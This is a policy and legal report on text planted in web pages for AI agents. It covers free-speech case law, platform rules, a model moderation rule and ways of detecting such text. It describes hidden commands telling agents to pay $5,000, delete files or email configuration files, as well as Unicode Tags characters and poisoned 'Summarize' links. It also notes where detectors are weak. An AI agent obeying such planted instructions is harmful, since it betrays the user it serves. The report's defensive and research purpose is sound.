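| EU, host | Enforcing its published rules | A reporting channel and reasons; quick action on known illegal content to keep its protection from liability | Whether a particular planted line is clearly illegal |
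| UK, search service | Removing or demoting pages under its own policies | Proportionate steps to keep illegal content out of people's results | Whether a person "encounters" text that only their agent reads |
| UK, forum | Removing posts under its own terms | Risk assessment, steps against priority offences such as fraud, and swift removal of known illegal content | The same doubt about hidden text |
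| UK, host | Taking down a site under its contract | Usually little under this Act if it only rents out server space | When a hosting service starts to count as one where users share content |

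## Free expression and text written for machines

A platform can legally remove a planted instruction and still suppress something worth saying. How much is lost depends partly on whether text addressed to a machine counts as speech. Around 2000, three US federal appeals courts considered that question for computer code and held that code can be speech even though a computer can run it. Two of them also allowed the government some scope to regulate what code does.

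### What a text says and what it does

As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method and described it in a paper, in source code, and in English instructions translated from the code. The State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish his work. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that "one drop" of such functionality doesn't cancel an author's protection. They noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said that this should not let officials license speech. They thought the English instructions were, if anything, closer to the heart of the First Amendment than the code. The opinion isn't binding, because the court withdrew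 it that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court then considers the code's function when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction, and the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it.

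*Universal v. Corley*, decided by the Second Circuit in 2001, dealt more directly with what code does. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that DeCSS was partly speech, because programmers can read and learn from it. But it upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted only the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film. The court compared this to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be valid even if some keys had slogans on them.

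Courts review a law more strictly if it restricts a text because of its message than if it restricts it because of its function. In the first case, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. In the second, it needs only a substantial interest, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary.

A planted instruction is harder to divide in this way, because the same words that a person can read also direct the machine. In a footnote, the judges in *Corley* predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for humans, and they considered such prose clearly protected. Yet they also wrote that what a programmer communicates to the computer itself is never protected. An English sentence hidden in a web page fits both descriptions, because anyone who opens the page's code can understand it and its author meant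 it for software.

The same court had earlier decided a case about ordinary words, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). A company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and instructed them to obey its signals without second-guessing. The Second Circuit held that the signals, as marketed, were not protected speech. They were meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient", so it made no difference that a person rather than a circuit passed the command on. The judges added that some customers had probably treated the signals as advice, which might well be protected, and warned against applying their reasoning to orders in general, such as a doctor's orders to a patient.

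By that reasoning, a hidden command for an agent to transfer $5,000 has a weak claim to protection. If the agent pays without asking, nobody has considered the command and decided to follow it. A hidden request to recommend a coffee machine has a somewhat better claim, because the shopper still reads the answer and chooses. But the seller's request is advertising, which loses First Amendment protection if it is misleading, as the court noted in *Vartuli*. A notice asking AI companies not to train on a page has the best claim, since it states the owner's wishes and leaves the company to decide how to respond.

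Reprinting the same words can also change their category. In a security lecture, for example, a lecturer can quote the $5,000 command to show students how an attack works. A law against planting the command would therefore have to depend on how the author uses the words rather than on a list of forbidden phrases.

Language models also follow their input less reliably than the machines in these cases. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, follows its input literally, while the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested ignored nearly all the planted instructions. A government that wanted to ban all text addressed to AI systems would struggle to show that most of it does any harm. It could more easily justify banning commands to steal or destroy, which can do serious harm even if they rarely succeed.

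### The separate dispute over AI outputs

Most recent writing on AI and free speech is about what chatbots produce. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot. Early in the case, the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The case settled in January 2026.

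Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. Its developers built it to say almost anything, including things they have never thought about or would reject, and its user is looking for something new from it. Salib contrasts this with a video game or a post on Twitter, where software carries a message that a person chose. Some weaker protection remains, because people have an interest in listening and in using tools to speak.

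*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, takes the opposite view. Barthold relies on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has applied to communist propaganda mailed from China, and holds that the source of a text doesn't matter if readers can judge the text for themselves. Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set limits on a model's answers. The digital rights group EFF made similar arguments in a brief in the *Garcia* case.

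Planted text is different because a person usually wrote it. Salib's main argument doesn't apply to that person, who is in the same position as the game designer or the Twitter user. A court could agree with Salib that an assistant's answer is nobody's speech and still hold that the web page the answer drew on is protected.

Barthold's argument about readers applies more directly, but it supports both sides. Someone who uses an assistant to search the web has an interest in access to what web authors wrote, including unpopular opinions, and removing pages narrows what the assistant can find. The same person also has an interest in answers that no seller has secretly steered. The right to receive information rests on people's ability to weigh it for themselves, which they can't do with text they never see.

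Some planted text has no meaningful human author, such as thousands of articles that an AI agent wrote after one general instruction to promote a company. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes protecting AI-made material only where a person made an expressive contribution and could roughly predict the result. Those articles would probably fail this test, while Saxton's hand-written lines about bins would pass. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, objects that no tool can reliably tell whether a person wrote or adopted a text, and that existing detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than others. Branum would instead ask whose rights a restriction burdens and whether the burden is justified. This approach is also better for platforms, because a fraudulent page does the same damage whether a person or a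 machine wrote it.

### A state ban and a platform's own rule

The First Amendment limits governments, so a private forum that deletes hidden text under its own rules doesn't violate the author's constitutional rights. The forum also has editorial rights of its own, and its rules can therefore go further than a law. It could ban every instruction to AI systems, including jokes, and an author who disliked the rule could post somewhere else.

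That freedom is less useful to an author when a dominant search engine adopts the rule, because a site dropped from its results can lose most of its readers. The practical effect can be similar to government censorship. It is reasonable to expect such a company to justify its rule by standards closer to those for a law, even where no court would require it to.

The state can also act through platforms. If a law made a search engine liable for every planted command in its results, the company would protect itself by removing anything that looked like one. Barthold describes how the Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), where a city had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Court struck the law down because a bookseller who is responsible for every page will stock fewer books, and the public will have less to read.

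The trial judge in *Universal v. Corley* similarly restricted links to DeCSS only where the people responsible for a link knew that the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread the program. The appeals court upheld the order but did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test that strict. A law with the same three conditions would punish someone who knowingly directs agents to a fraudulent page, but not a search engine that had indexed the page automatically.

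### What over-removal would cost

Security researchers would be among the first to suffer, because much of what phrase-matching finds is material about attacks. They need to quote attacks exactly, since small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works. The judges in *Corley* explained that letting programmers publish only descriptions of code would hamper their discussions, much as musicians would be hampered if they could only describe a score. A researcher could post a screenshot instead, but blind readers could not use it and other researchers could not easily search or copy its text.

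Uncertainty about what is allowed can keep people from speaking even before anyone removes anything. The Ninth Circuit found that Bernstein's long and fruitless correspondence with the government showed how unclear rules deter scientists from publishing. Similarly, if a filter removes a teacher's tutorial, the teacher may decide not to write another.

Satire is also at risk. Most of the injection attempts that Andrews found in response headers were pranks, and an instruction for assistants to answer in rhyme is a joke that some visitors will enjoy finding. Thomas Germain's false page about hot dogs was both a joke and reporting. A platform that deleted it as manipulation would have removed evidence of how easily AI answers repeat an unsupported claim.

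Some text addressed to machines is protest. Bernstein wrote his program partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not a related kind of software, and he showed that this other software could easily be turned into encryption. A site owner who tells scrapers to return nonsense may also be making a point about AI companies, as well as trying to spoil their data. That message is cruder than Bernstein's, but speech doesn't have to be sophisticated for courts to protect it.

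A broad filter for hidden text could also delete publishers' terms of use and the text that websites include for screen readers, such as a link's full description or a shortcut past the menu. Removing the screen-reader text would make pages harder for blind people to use, although nobody wrote that text to influence an AI system.

### The case against protecting hidden commands

The strongest reply is that a hidden command takes a decision away from the user and gives the public almost nothing in return, because people can't debate text they don't see. In *Vartuli*, the judges considered the usual reasons for protecting speech, including the search for truth, personal autonomy and democratic government, and found that the trading signals served none of them. The same is true of an instruction to email private files, written in white text on a white background. Deleting it doesn't deprive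 readers of any opinion or fact that the author wanted them to have.

The argument about public debate is weak by itself, because much protected speech contributes little to debate. American courts protect information with no political or artistic content, including drug prices. The user's loss of choice is the better reason, though that loss and concealment don't always occur together.

An instruction to an AI agent can do harm even when people can see it. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a betting site, with a command visible in its footer. An agent that obeyed the command would have harmed its user just as much as if the text had been hidden. A visible instruction has more value as speech than a hidden one because people can notice it, complain and answer back, but the case for removing this one rests on the site's fraud.

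Some instructions written for machines help human readers. Google found site owners asking AI summaries to include relevant context. A museum might hide a note on its page asking assistants to mention that the lift is out of order, and a visitor in a wheelchair would be glad the assistant followed it. The note doesn't take away any choice, provided that it is true and the assistant can ignore it. The museum would do better to show the warning to everyone, but its failure to do so doesn't justify deleting the note.

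A platform may also be able to protect users without removing anyone's words. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that the company's legal assistant reads imported Word and PDF files through optical character recognition, which captures only what a person could see. (The company is describing its own product.) Under *Corley*, the existence of a less restrictive method wouldn't defeat a law aimed purely at function, but it would count heavily against a law aimed at a message. A platform that cares about expression should consider such a method before deleting anything.

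### When the platform also sells the AI

Companies such as Google and Microsoft both run platforms and sell AI assistants, so they have a commercial reason to treat opt-out notices and pranks as manipulation. If such a company bans these notices and pranks, it is using its control over what people publish to settle a dispute in which it has a stake.

The speech problem is most serious when the text is criticism. People often show that an AI system is unreliable by making it fail in public, as Germain did, so a company that bans text that makes assistants fail could remove the most persuasive evidence against its own assistant. It could sincerely believe that it was protecting users, as it would be if it removed a fake bank page.

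Dependence also makes authors cautious. The Ninth Circuit cited a report in which software companies said they had good reason to keep quiet about export controls, because they needed licences from the officials they would be criticizing. A publisher that gets most of its visitors from one search engine is in a similar position if the company that runs the search engine also sells an assistant.

Outsiders could test for bias by checking whether the platform treats hidden text aimed at its own assistant the same way as hidden text aimed at a competitor's. Equal treatment wouldn't rule out bias, since a ban on opt-out notices benefits every AI company and harms authors. A rule limited to text that harms the assistant's user would avoid most of this problem.

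### Which restrictions are easiest to justify

The table runs roughly from the easiest restriction to the hardest.

| What the rule would ban | As a law | As a platform's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planting commands to steal, destroy or pay without authorization | Strong case, if teaching and research are exempt | Strong case, with the same exemption |
| A seller's hidden requests for recommendations | Good case where the result misleads shoppers | Strong case |
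| All hidden text addressed to AI systems | Weak, because it would catch notices, traps and helpful guidance | Reasonable in forum comments, too broad for a search engine |
| All visible instructions to AI systems | Very weak | Weak, unless the forum has a narrow purpose |
| Jokes, protests and opt-out notices that hinder AI products | Very weak | Weak, and suspect if the platform sells such a product |
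| Articles that promote a political view in order to influence AI answers | Weakest | Hard to apply without judging opinions |

The Pravda network would fall in the last row. Its articles are visible, and Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, so courts would apply strict scrutiny to a law against writing such articles for AI systems. A search engine can do better by demoting the network for publishing millions of near-duplicate pages that few people read, and applying the same rule to pro-Ukrainian or commercial networks.

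## Writing a rule that separates manipulation from legitimate use

The best-known platform rules against prompt injection mostly protect the platform's own AI products. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for a shopping agent to send $5,000 to a stranger. If another company made the agent, the instruction may not violate Bing's or X's rules on prompt injection, though it would probably violate their rules on fraud. A platform that wants to protect everyone's agents without banning tutorials and opt-out notices needs different wording.

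### What the existing rules cover

Microsoft was early to name prompt injection as a problem. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported the new guideline on 1 July 2024. The guideline, as quoted by Schwartz in *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, banned content that "attempts to perform prompt injection attacks on language models used by Bing". A site that broke it could lose its ranking or its place in the index. The guideline did not define an attack, and it covered only the models Bing used.

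Microsoft rewrote its Bing Webmaster Guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) shows that the new introduction extends them to Copilot and to "grounding API results", which are search results that other software can use as the basis for AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft expanded the brief ban on prompt injection into a full section, "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", about attempts to interfere with language models used by Bing or Copilot. The rule on keyword stuffing, now called "Keyword Stuffing and Artificially Engineered Language", also covers text designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

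It is hard to tell what counts as "artificially engineered", because the same guidelines also include advice on generative engine optimization. Microsoft advises site owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put the essential information near the top, so that AI answers are more likely to use the page. A shop that moves its prices to the top of a page to get cited by Copilot is following this advice, but it has also designed the page to trigger a citation.

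The guidelines are clearer about opting out. Microsoft itself asks site owners to write some text for machines alone, such as the NOARCHIVE tag, which visitors never see and which keeps a page out of Copilot's responses.

Google's policy is broader. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) describes this as an application of existing rules rather than a new rule. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Its rule on hidden text covers content placed on a page "solely to manipulate search engines and not to be easily viewable by human visitors". Examples include white text on a white background, text behind an image and text with a font size of zero.

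Google's rule against hidden text exempts slideshows, tooltips, tabs that open to show more text, and text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help their users. These exceptions are worth copying. A tab and a block of white text may rely on similar code, so Google distinguishes them by the purpose of the hiding.

The $5,000 line doesn't fit this policy neatly, because whoever wrote it wants a payment and may not care about Google's rankings or answers. Google could still act under its rules on scams or on "malicious practices", which cover pages that compromise a user's security. Its policy therefore protects people who use Google Search as well as Google's own AI, but it doesn't cover someone whose agent reaches the page another way.

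Coverage of Google's policy shows how scattered guidance creates uncertainty. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the policies, but Google's spam policy has no rule of that name. The sentence PPC Land quotes only advises that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land also reports an informal warning from Google and Bing in February 2026 that separate Markdown pages for AI crawlers count as cloaking. Google's written definition of cloaking requires an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users, and an accurate Markdown copy would not meet it. A site owner can't tell from this whether Google will enforce the warning or the written definition.

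X's terms of 15 January 2026 added a ban on attempts to bypass the platform's controls, including through "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and "prompt engineering or injection", according to a comparison with the November 2024 terms in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Users could easily have missed the ban, since X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentioned only additional prohibitions against interfering with the services. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) says that newer terms, effective 9 October, make users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. It lists no change to the injection clause.

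X's clause protects X's own controls. A post that hijacks a reader's shopping agent doesn't bypass those controls, so the clause would cover it only if read broadly. "Prompt engineering" is also an odd thing to prohibit, because it usually just means wording a request well. The clause makes sense only if X applies it just to prompt engineering that bypasses its controls.

GitHub's acceptable use policies did not mention prompt injection in June 2026, but they protect more people than the rules that do mention it. GitHub prohibits fraud, phishing and the use of its servers to try to gain unauthorized access to "any service, device, data, account or network", no matter whose agent the attacker targets. It also bans direct support for unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which it defines to include data loss. A planted command to delete files fits that definition well, and the $5,000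 line would fall under fraud.

GitHub also has the most developed exception for research. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), it explicitly permitted "dual-use" material, which can help both defenders and attackers. The ban on supporting attacks applies only to content "with no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". GitHub recommends, but doesn't require, that researchers describe any harmful content in a disclaimer and name someone to contact. It is stricter about npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, because people use npm to install and run code rather than to study it.

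### Rules that never mention machine readers

Reddit does not appear to have a sitewide rule about text written for machine readers, but it removes some of that text. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that the company treats stealth marketing aimed at chatbots as spam. One marketer told Bloomberg, which wrote the article, that creating new forums, and so becoming their moderator, had helped some clients in niche industries get cited.

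Otterly, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, tried the same approach in a 60-day experiment on Reddit. Tousseyn (2026) recounts in *Reddit GEO in 2026* that Reddit removed all four communities Otterly had created for the experiment, along with 240 posts that had attracted 474 AI citations. Reddit cited its Rule 2, on content manipulation, and Tousseyn admits that the company had "injected the engagement". Reddit could act on the faked activity without deciding whether the intended audience was people or machines.

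Reddit's Rule 8 is much vaguer, telling users not to break the site or interfere with its normal use. Clarifications that Reddit published in 2026 cover scraping and accounts run by bots and AI agents, but not what those agents read. Yet in December 2025 Reddit used Rule 8 to ban r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users that discussed ways around AI safety filters. PiunikaWeb reports that the ban notice cited the rule without further explanation, and that users speculated about Reddit's data deals with AI companies. Reddit may have had a good reason for the ban, but nobody could have worked out beforehand from Rule 8 which discussions of prompts it allowed.

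Volunteer moderators can write narrower rules for their own forums. In June 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers said that vendors were using the forum to influence AI answers, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search results* (2026). They banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those subjects to weekly threads. The rule is easy to enforce because a moderator only has to recognize the subject, but people with honest questions have to use the weekly threads too.

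Wikipedia's page on large language models prohibits editors from using AI to generate or rewrite articles, apart from translation and basic copyediting. Wikipedia does not appear to have a specific rule on text planted for AI systems that read its articles. Editors can still remove planted praise for being promotional or lacking a reliable source.

### Five tests

A rule can protect users of every AI system if it asks what a text would do to people, whichever company made the system. Five questions cover most of what a moderator needs to know:

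1. Is the text addressed to a machine?
2. Is it concealed from people?
3. Does it try to replace the user's task?
4. Would it cause harm or deception if a machine acted on it?
5. Did whoever runs the process authorize it?

A text should break the rule only if it is addressed to a machine, is unauthorized, and would cause harm or deception. It must also be either concealed or meant to replace the user's task. If the rule required both, an attacker could evade it by displaying a destructive command openly. Without this last condition, the rule would become a general ban on misleading pages, which is far broader than a platform needs to deal with machine-directed content.

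Text is **addressed to a machine** if its author expected a machine to act on it. A line that begins by greeting AI assistants is easy to classify, as is a prompt inside a link that opens an assistant. An instruction quoted in a tutorial is addressed to the tutorial's readers, even though a model might mistakenly follow it. Attackers can call their own text an example, so a moderator should check that people can see it, since white text on a white background can't teach readers anything.

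To decide whether text is **concealed from people**, a platform can borrow Google's exceptions for tabs, tooltips and real screen-reader text. It should also count a prompt as concealed if it sits behind a link whose label describes something else. Text in response headers and metadata is always out of sight, which is one reason concealment alone can't be enough to classify text as manipulation.

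To apply the third test, a moderator has to imagine an ordinary request. If someone asks for a summary and the page tells the agent to make a payment, that instruction is an attempt to replace the task. If someone asks an agent to follow a setup guide, the guide's instructions are the task. For a skill in a registry, a reviewer should compare the instructions with the skill's description. For example, a skill for formatting spreadsheets has no reason to collect passwords.

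The fourth test is whether the text asks for or claims something that would cause real harm. The platform doesn't have to prove that the text changed any model's output. Harmless text passes, such as an instruction to answer in rhyme or a hidden museum note that truthfully mentions a broken lift.

**Authorized** means that whoever runs the process the text affects has given permission, within the limits of their own authority. A conference can test its reviewers, but it can't authorize anyone to delete the reviewers' files. The litigant in Connecticut who called a hidden prompt an "audit" still needed the court's permission.

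### The tests applied to eight cases

In the table, the last column names the test whose removal would reverse the result.

| Case | Addressed to a machine? | Concealed? | Replaces the task? | Harm or deception? | Authorized? | Result | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial quoting an injection | No | No | Yes, if obeyed | Yes, if obeyed | No | Allowed | Addressed to a machine |
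| Opt-out notice in a response header | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Allowed | Harm or deception |
| "Summarize" button that plants a "trusted source" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Banned | Concealment |
| Conference trap for AI-written reviews | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the reviewer | Yes | Allowed | Authorization |
| Alt text stuffed with invented expert praise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Banned | Concealment |
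| Visible list in which a company misleadingly ranks itself first | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Outside this rule | None alone |
| Visible command to delete the reader's files | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Banned | Replaces the task |
| Hidden order to return random numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No | Usually allowed | Harm or deception |

A rule that ignored the intended reader would ban the tutorial, along with news reports and research that reproduce an attack exactly.

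Without the concealment test, the rule would allow both the button and the alt text. The person who clicks "Summarize" gets a summary, so the button adds something to the task without replacing it. But the person has agreed only to the summary, and the rest of the prompt is hidden in the link. The alt text contains no command. Blind visitors may hear it, but it is concealed from most people, and it deprives blind visitors of the description they need.

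The visible deletion command shows why a ban on hidden text alone is too weak. Remove the test about replacing the task, and a site owner could print the command in a footer and comply with the rule. (If the owner hid the same command, the concealment test would catch it anyway.)

Removing the harm test would do the most damage to legitimate publishers, because every hidden opt-out notice would break the rule. The owner doesn't have the AI company's permission and doesn't need it, since the notice only states the owner's wishes. ICML's trap depends on authorization because it does harm the person using the AI system, who may lose a paper over it. The conference's authority over its own reviewing makes that harm acceptable, but authors who hid requests for good reviews had no such authority.

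Instructions to output random numbers are the hardest to classify, and they matter because they were the most common planted instruction in the largest web study. An assistant that obeyed one would fail its user. Usually the output would be obvious nonsense, and the user could open the page instead, but someone who asked for a price might believe a random number. A platform could reasonably ban these instructions on pages about medicine or money, where a wrong figure can do serious harm, and tolerate them on a personal blog. Instructions to give plausible false facts should count as manipulation on any page.

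No single test settles whether the rule should cover the visible list. To include it, a platform would have to drop both concealment and replacement of the task as criteria, and the rule would then cover any misleading page written with AI answers in mind. Bing's phrase about engineered language and Google's definition of spam might already cover such pages. A separate rule on false advertising or undisclosed promotion would work better, because a moderator would judge whether the ranking is honest and wouldn't have to guess whether the company was writing for shoppers or for ChatGPT.

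### Model wording

A platform could adopt the following text and adjust it to its service:

> You may not publish text meant for AI systems if acting on it would cause real harm or mislead someone about something important, and you have either hidden the text from people or written it to make an AI system abandon the task its user gave it. Text is hidden if an ordinary visitor would not see it in normal use. This includes a prompt inside a link whose label does not mention it, but not tabs, menus or tooltips that help visitors, or accurate descriptions for people who use screen readers. This rule protects users of any company's AI system, and we may enforce it even if no system acted on the text. You may quote or explain such text for teaching, reporting or research if readers can see it and tell that it is an example. You may joke about AI systems, criticize them or show their mistakes if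 you do not cause the harm described above. You may also tell AI systems not to read, copy or train on your work, and direct AI tools that work on your own project, within that project. You may place a hidden check in a process that you run, or with permission from whoever runs it. None of these permissions allows you to damage another person's device or data, or to take their money or private information.

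"Real harm" and "something important" leave room for judgment, so a platform should publish examples to help moderators apply them consistently. The eight cases would be a reasonable start. The published terms should contain the whole rule, rather than leaving part of it in interviews and posts, as happened with the informal warnings about Markdown pages. EU law also requires clear terms.

Some services need to change the list of permissions. A package registry should follow GitHub's approach to npm and refuse working attacks in packages that people install, even if the author labels them as research. A forum can go further than the model rule and ban all hidden text in comments, but that ban would be too broad for a search engine.

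Live experiments are harder to allow than quotations. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, has a definition of good-faith AI research that covers testing for flaws in a way "designed to avoid any harm". HackerOne wrote it for people who test an AI system directly, but a platform can apply the same standard to test pages. Saxton's fake council page might not have met that standard, because a stranger's assistant could have found it and obeyed the order to email configuration files. A safer test would ask for something harmless, such as an unusual word, and run on a page that only the researcher's own agents can open. A researcher who needs a public page could tell the host beforehand and take the page down when the test ends.

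## Detecting the content at scale

To enforce such a rule, a platform has to find the few pages that break it among millions or billions that don't. No single check is both fast enough to run on every page and accurate enough to justify a penalty. A platform can build a pipeline in which a fast check picks out suspicious pages and slower checks examine only those, but the later checks can't catch anything the first one misses.

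### Searching for known phrases

Phrase matching requires the least computation. Khodayari and colleagues considered machine-learning detectors for their survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, but judged them too computationally demanding to run on that many pages. They instead used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for every phrase on a list in one pass through the text, so searching for 3,963 phrases takes little longer than searching for one. Collecting the pages still took 50 parallel workers about four weeks.

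This method detects copied text well, and most of the injections in that survey were copied from a few templates. It misses commands phrased in unusual words and nearly all false praise. It also can't distinguish an attack from a warning about the attack.

Google ran into this last problem in its sweep of the web, where most of the raw matches came from research papers, security articles and blog posts that quoted attacks. Having Gemini check whether a passage looked out of place helped, because a quoted command fits in a tutorial but not on a restaurant menu. But a conference trap or a notice to scrapers can look just as out of place, so this check finds odd text but doesn't show that it is harmful.

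A phrase matcher can look safer in testing than it is. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran one on a general collection of prompts, where it flagged no harmless prompts but found only 3.5% of the attacks. On 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects, it wrongly flagged 23%. A platform that had tested it only on general text would not have known how often it would flag people who write about security.

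### Comparing what people see with what software reads

A platform can also look for the hiding itself. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this for web pages and PDFs. It takes each passage that resembles an instruction to an AI system, finds the area of the page where the passage should appear, and makes a picture of that area. Optical character recognition (OCR) then reads the text in the picture. Words that are in the file but not in the picture must be hidden. The tool doesn't need to know how the author hid them, and in Murray's tests it caught nine methods, including text placed off the page and a font that draws every letter as a blank. (OCR can read almost-white text on a white background that a person would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.)

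PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, mostly CVs and academic papers. It also flagged three of 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. In two cases the OCR had misread letters from outside the English alphabet, and the third contained very small print. ICML had earlier found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers, so either the published versions no longer contained them or the tool missed them.

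The method is slow, averaging 68 seconds per ICML paper and 44 seconds per document in the other collection on a laptop. At 44 seconds each, 1.2 billion pages would take that laptop more than 1,600 years. A search company has far more computers and already renders many pages to index them, but it would still want to run the comparison on only a small selection.

PhantomLint selects text using ten sample phrases, including requests for a good review and praise for a job candidate, so it would probably overlook the plain lists of skills that make up most hidden text in résumés. A platform could compare the whole page instead, but it would have to account for every menu, closed tab and screen-reader label. Headers, comments and metadata need no comparison, because visitors never see them and software can read them directly.

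### Checking for invisible characters

Authors can also write in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a block called Tags that duplicates ordinary letters, digits and punctuation in a form almost no font displays. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains that several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them. Finding them takes very little computation, because software only has to look for certain character numbers. The software can also convert them back into readable letters and pass the message to the next stage.

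An invisible character is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file, though some may show up in other programs. Many have legitimate uses. Some Persian words and family emoji need zero-width characters to display correctly, and watermarking methods covered in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) use them too. Tags characters are part of the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, and a teacher may hide them in an assignment to catch answers copied from a chatbot. A stray zero-width character usually doesn't warrant the closer look that a long run of Tags characters does.

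### Asking a model to judge intent

Language models can recognize a command however its author words it, but they cost more and accuse many innocent pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested 16 models on 9,175 pairs of web pages. Most of the injections came from live websites that a working browser agent had read. The two pages in each pair were the same except that one contained an injection, so a model couldn't score well just by recognizing a suspicious kind of site. These are some of the results for HTML, with the first column of figures worked out from the published accuracy:

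| Detector | Injected pages found | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (small, trained for this task) | about 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 98% | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the large general models cost between $19 and $181. If ordinary pages were as long as those in the test, screening 1.2 billion of them would cost about $216,000 with the small detector and between $23 million and $217 million with the large models.

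The small detector had an advantage because Chen and colleagues had trained it on other pages from the same collection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Liu set fifteen detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent texts, then measured how many attacks they found. PIGuard found 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that had supplied 1,116 of its training examples, but only 2% in AgentDojo, which consists of records that an agent receives from its tools. Horizon-Labs, trained on material more like those records, found 82% in AgentDojo and 38% in BIPIA. PIGuard also falsely flagged a message saying only that a password had been updated, giving it the top suspicion score.

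Innocent features of a page can confuse models too. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) added harmless items that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to their test pages. Average accuracy was about 90% on pages without them and 81% on pages with three. They also compared detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are attacks with the share of attacks found. Their own detector scored 90.4%, and the others scored between 35% and 86%. They suggest sending borderline cases to slower models that reason more carefully.

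Researchers have also built tests for over-flagging. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". No open-source detector tested then scored above 60% on the paper's measure, where guessing would score 50%. Newer detectors do much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), false positive rates on NotInject ranged from zero to 10.6%. The worst detector, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of texts with three.

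That progress may not extend to what people write outside a test. Shire and Kim trained a detector that sorted ordinary prompts almost perfectly but wrongly flagged 31% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. After they added 419 harmless examples to its training, the error rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written specially for the test but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. A simpler detector in the same study gave an 85% probability of attack to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking.

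All these detection rates are upper limits, because attackers who can reword their text to evade a particular detector will get more of it through.

Long documents cause a separate problem because many detectors split a text into short windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each window has a probability *p* of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a document with *N* windows has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* of being wrongly flagged. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of being wrongly flagged if the error rate is 1% per window. To keep the document's error rate at 1%, the rate for each window would have to be about one in 40,000.

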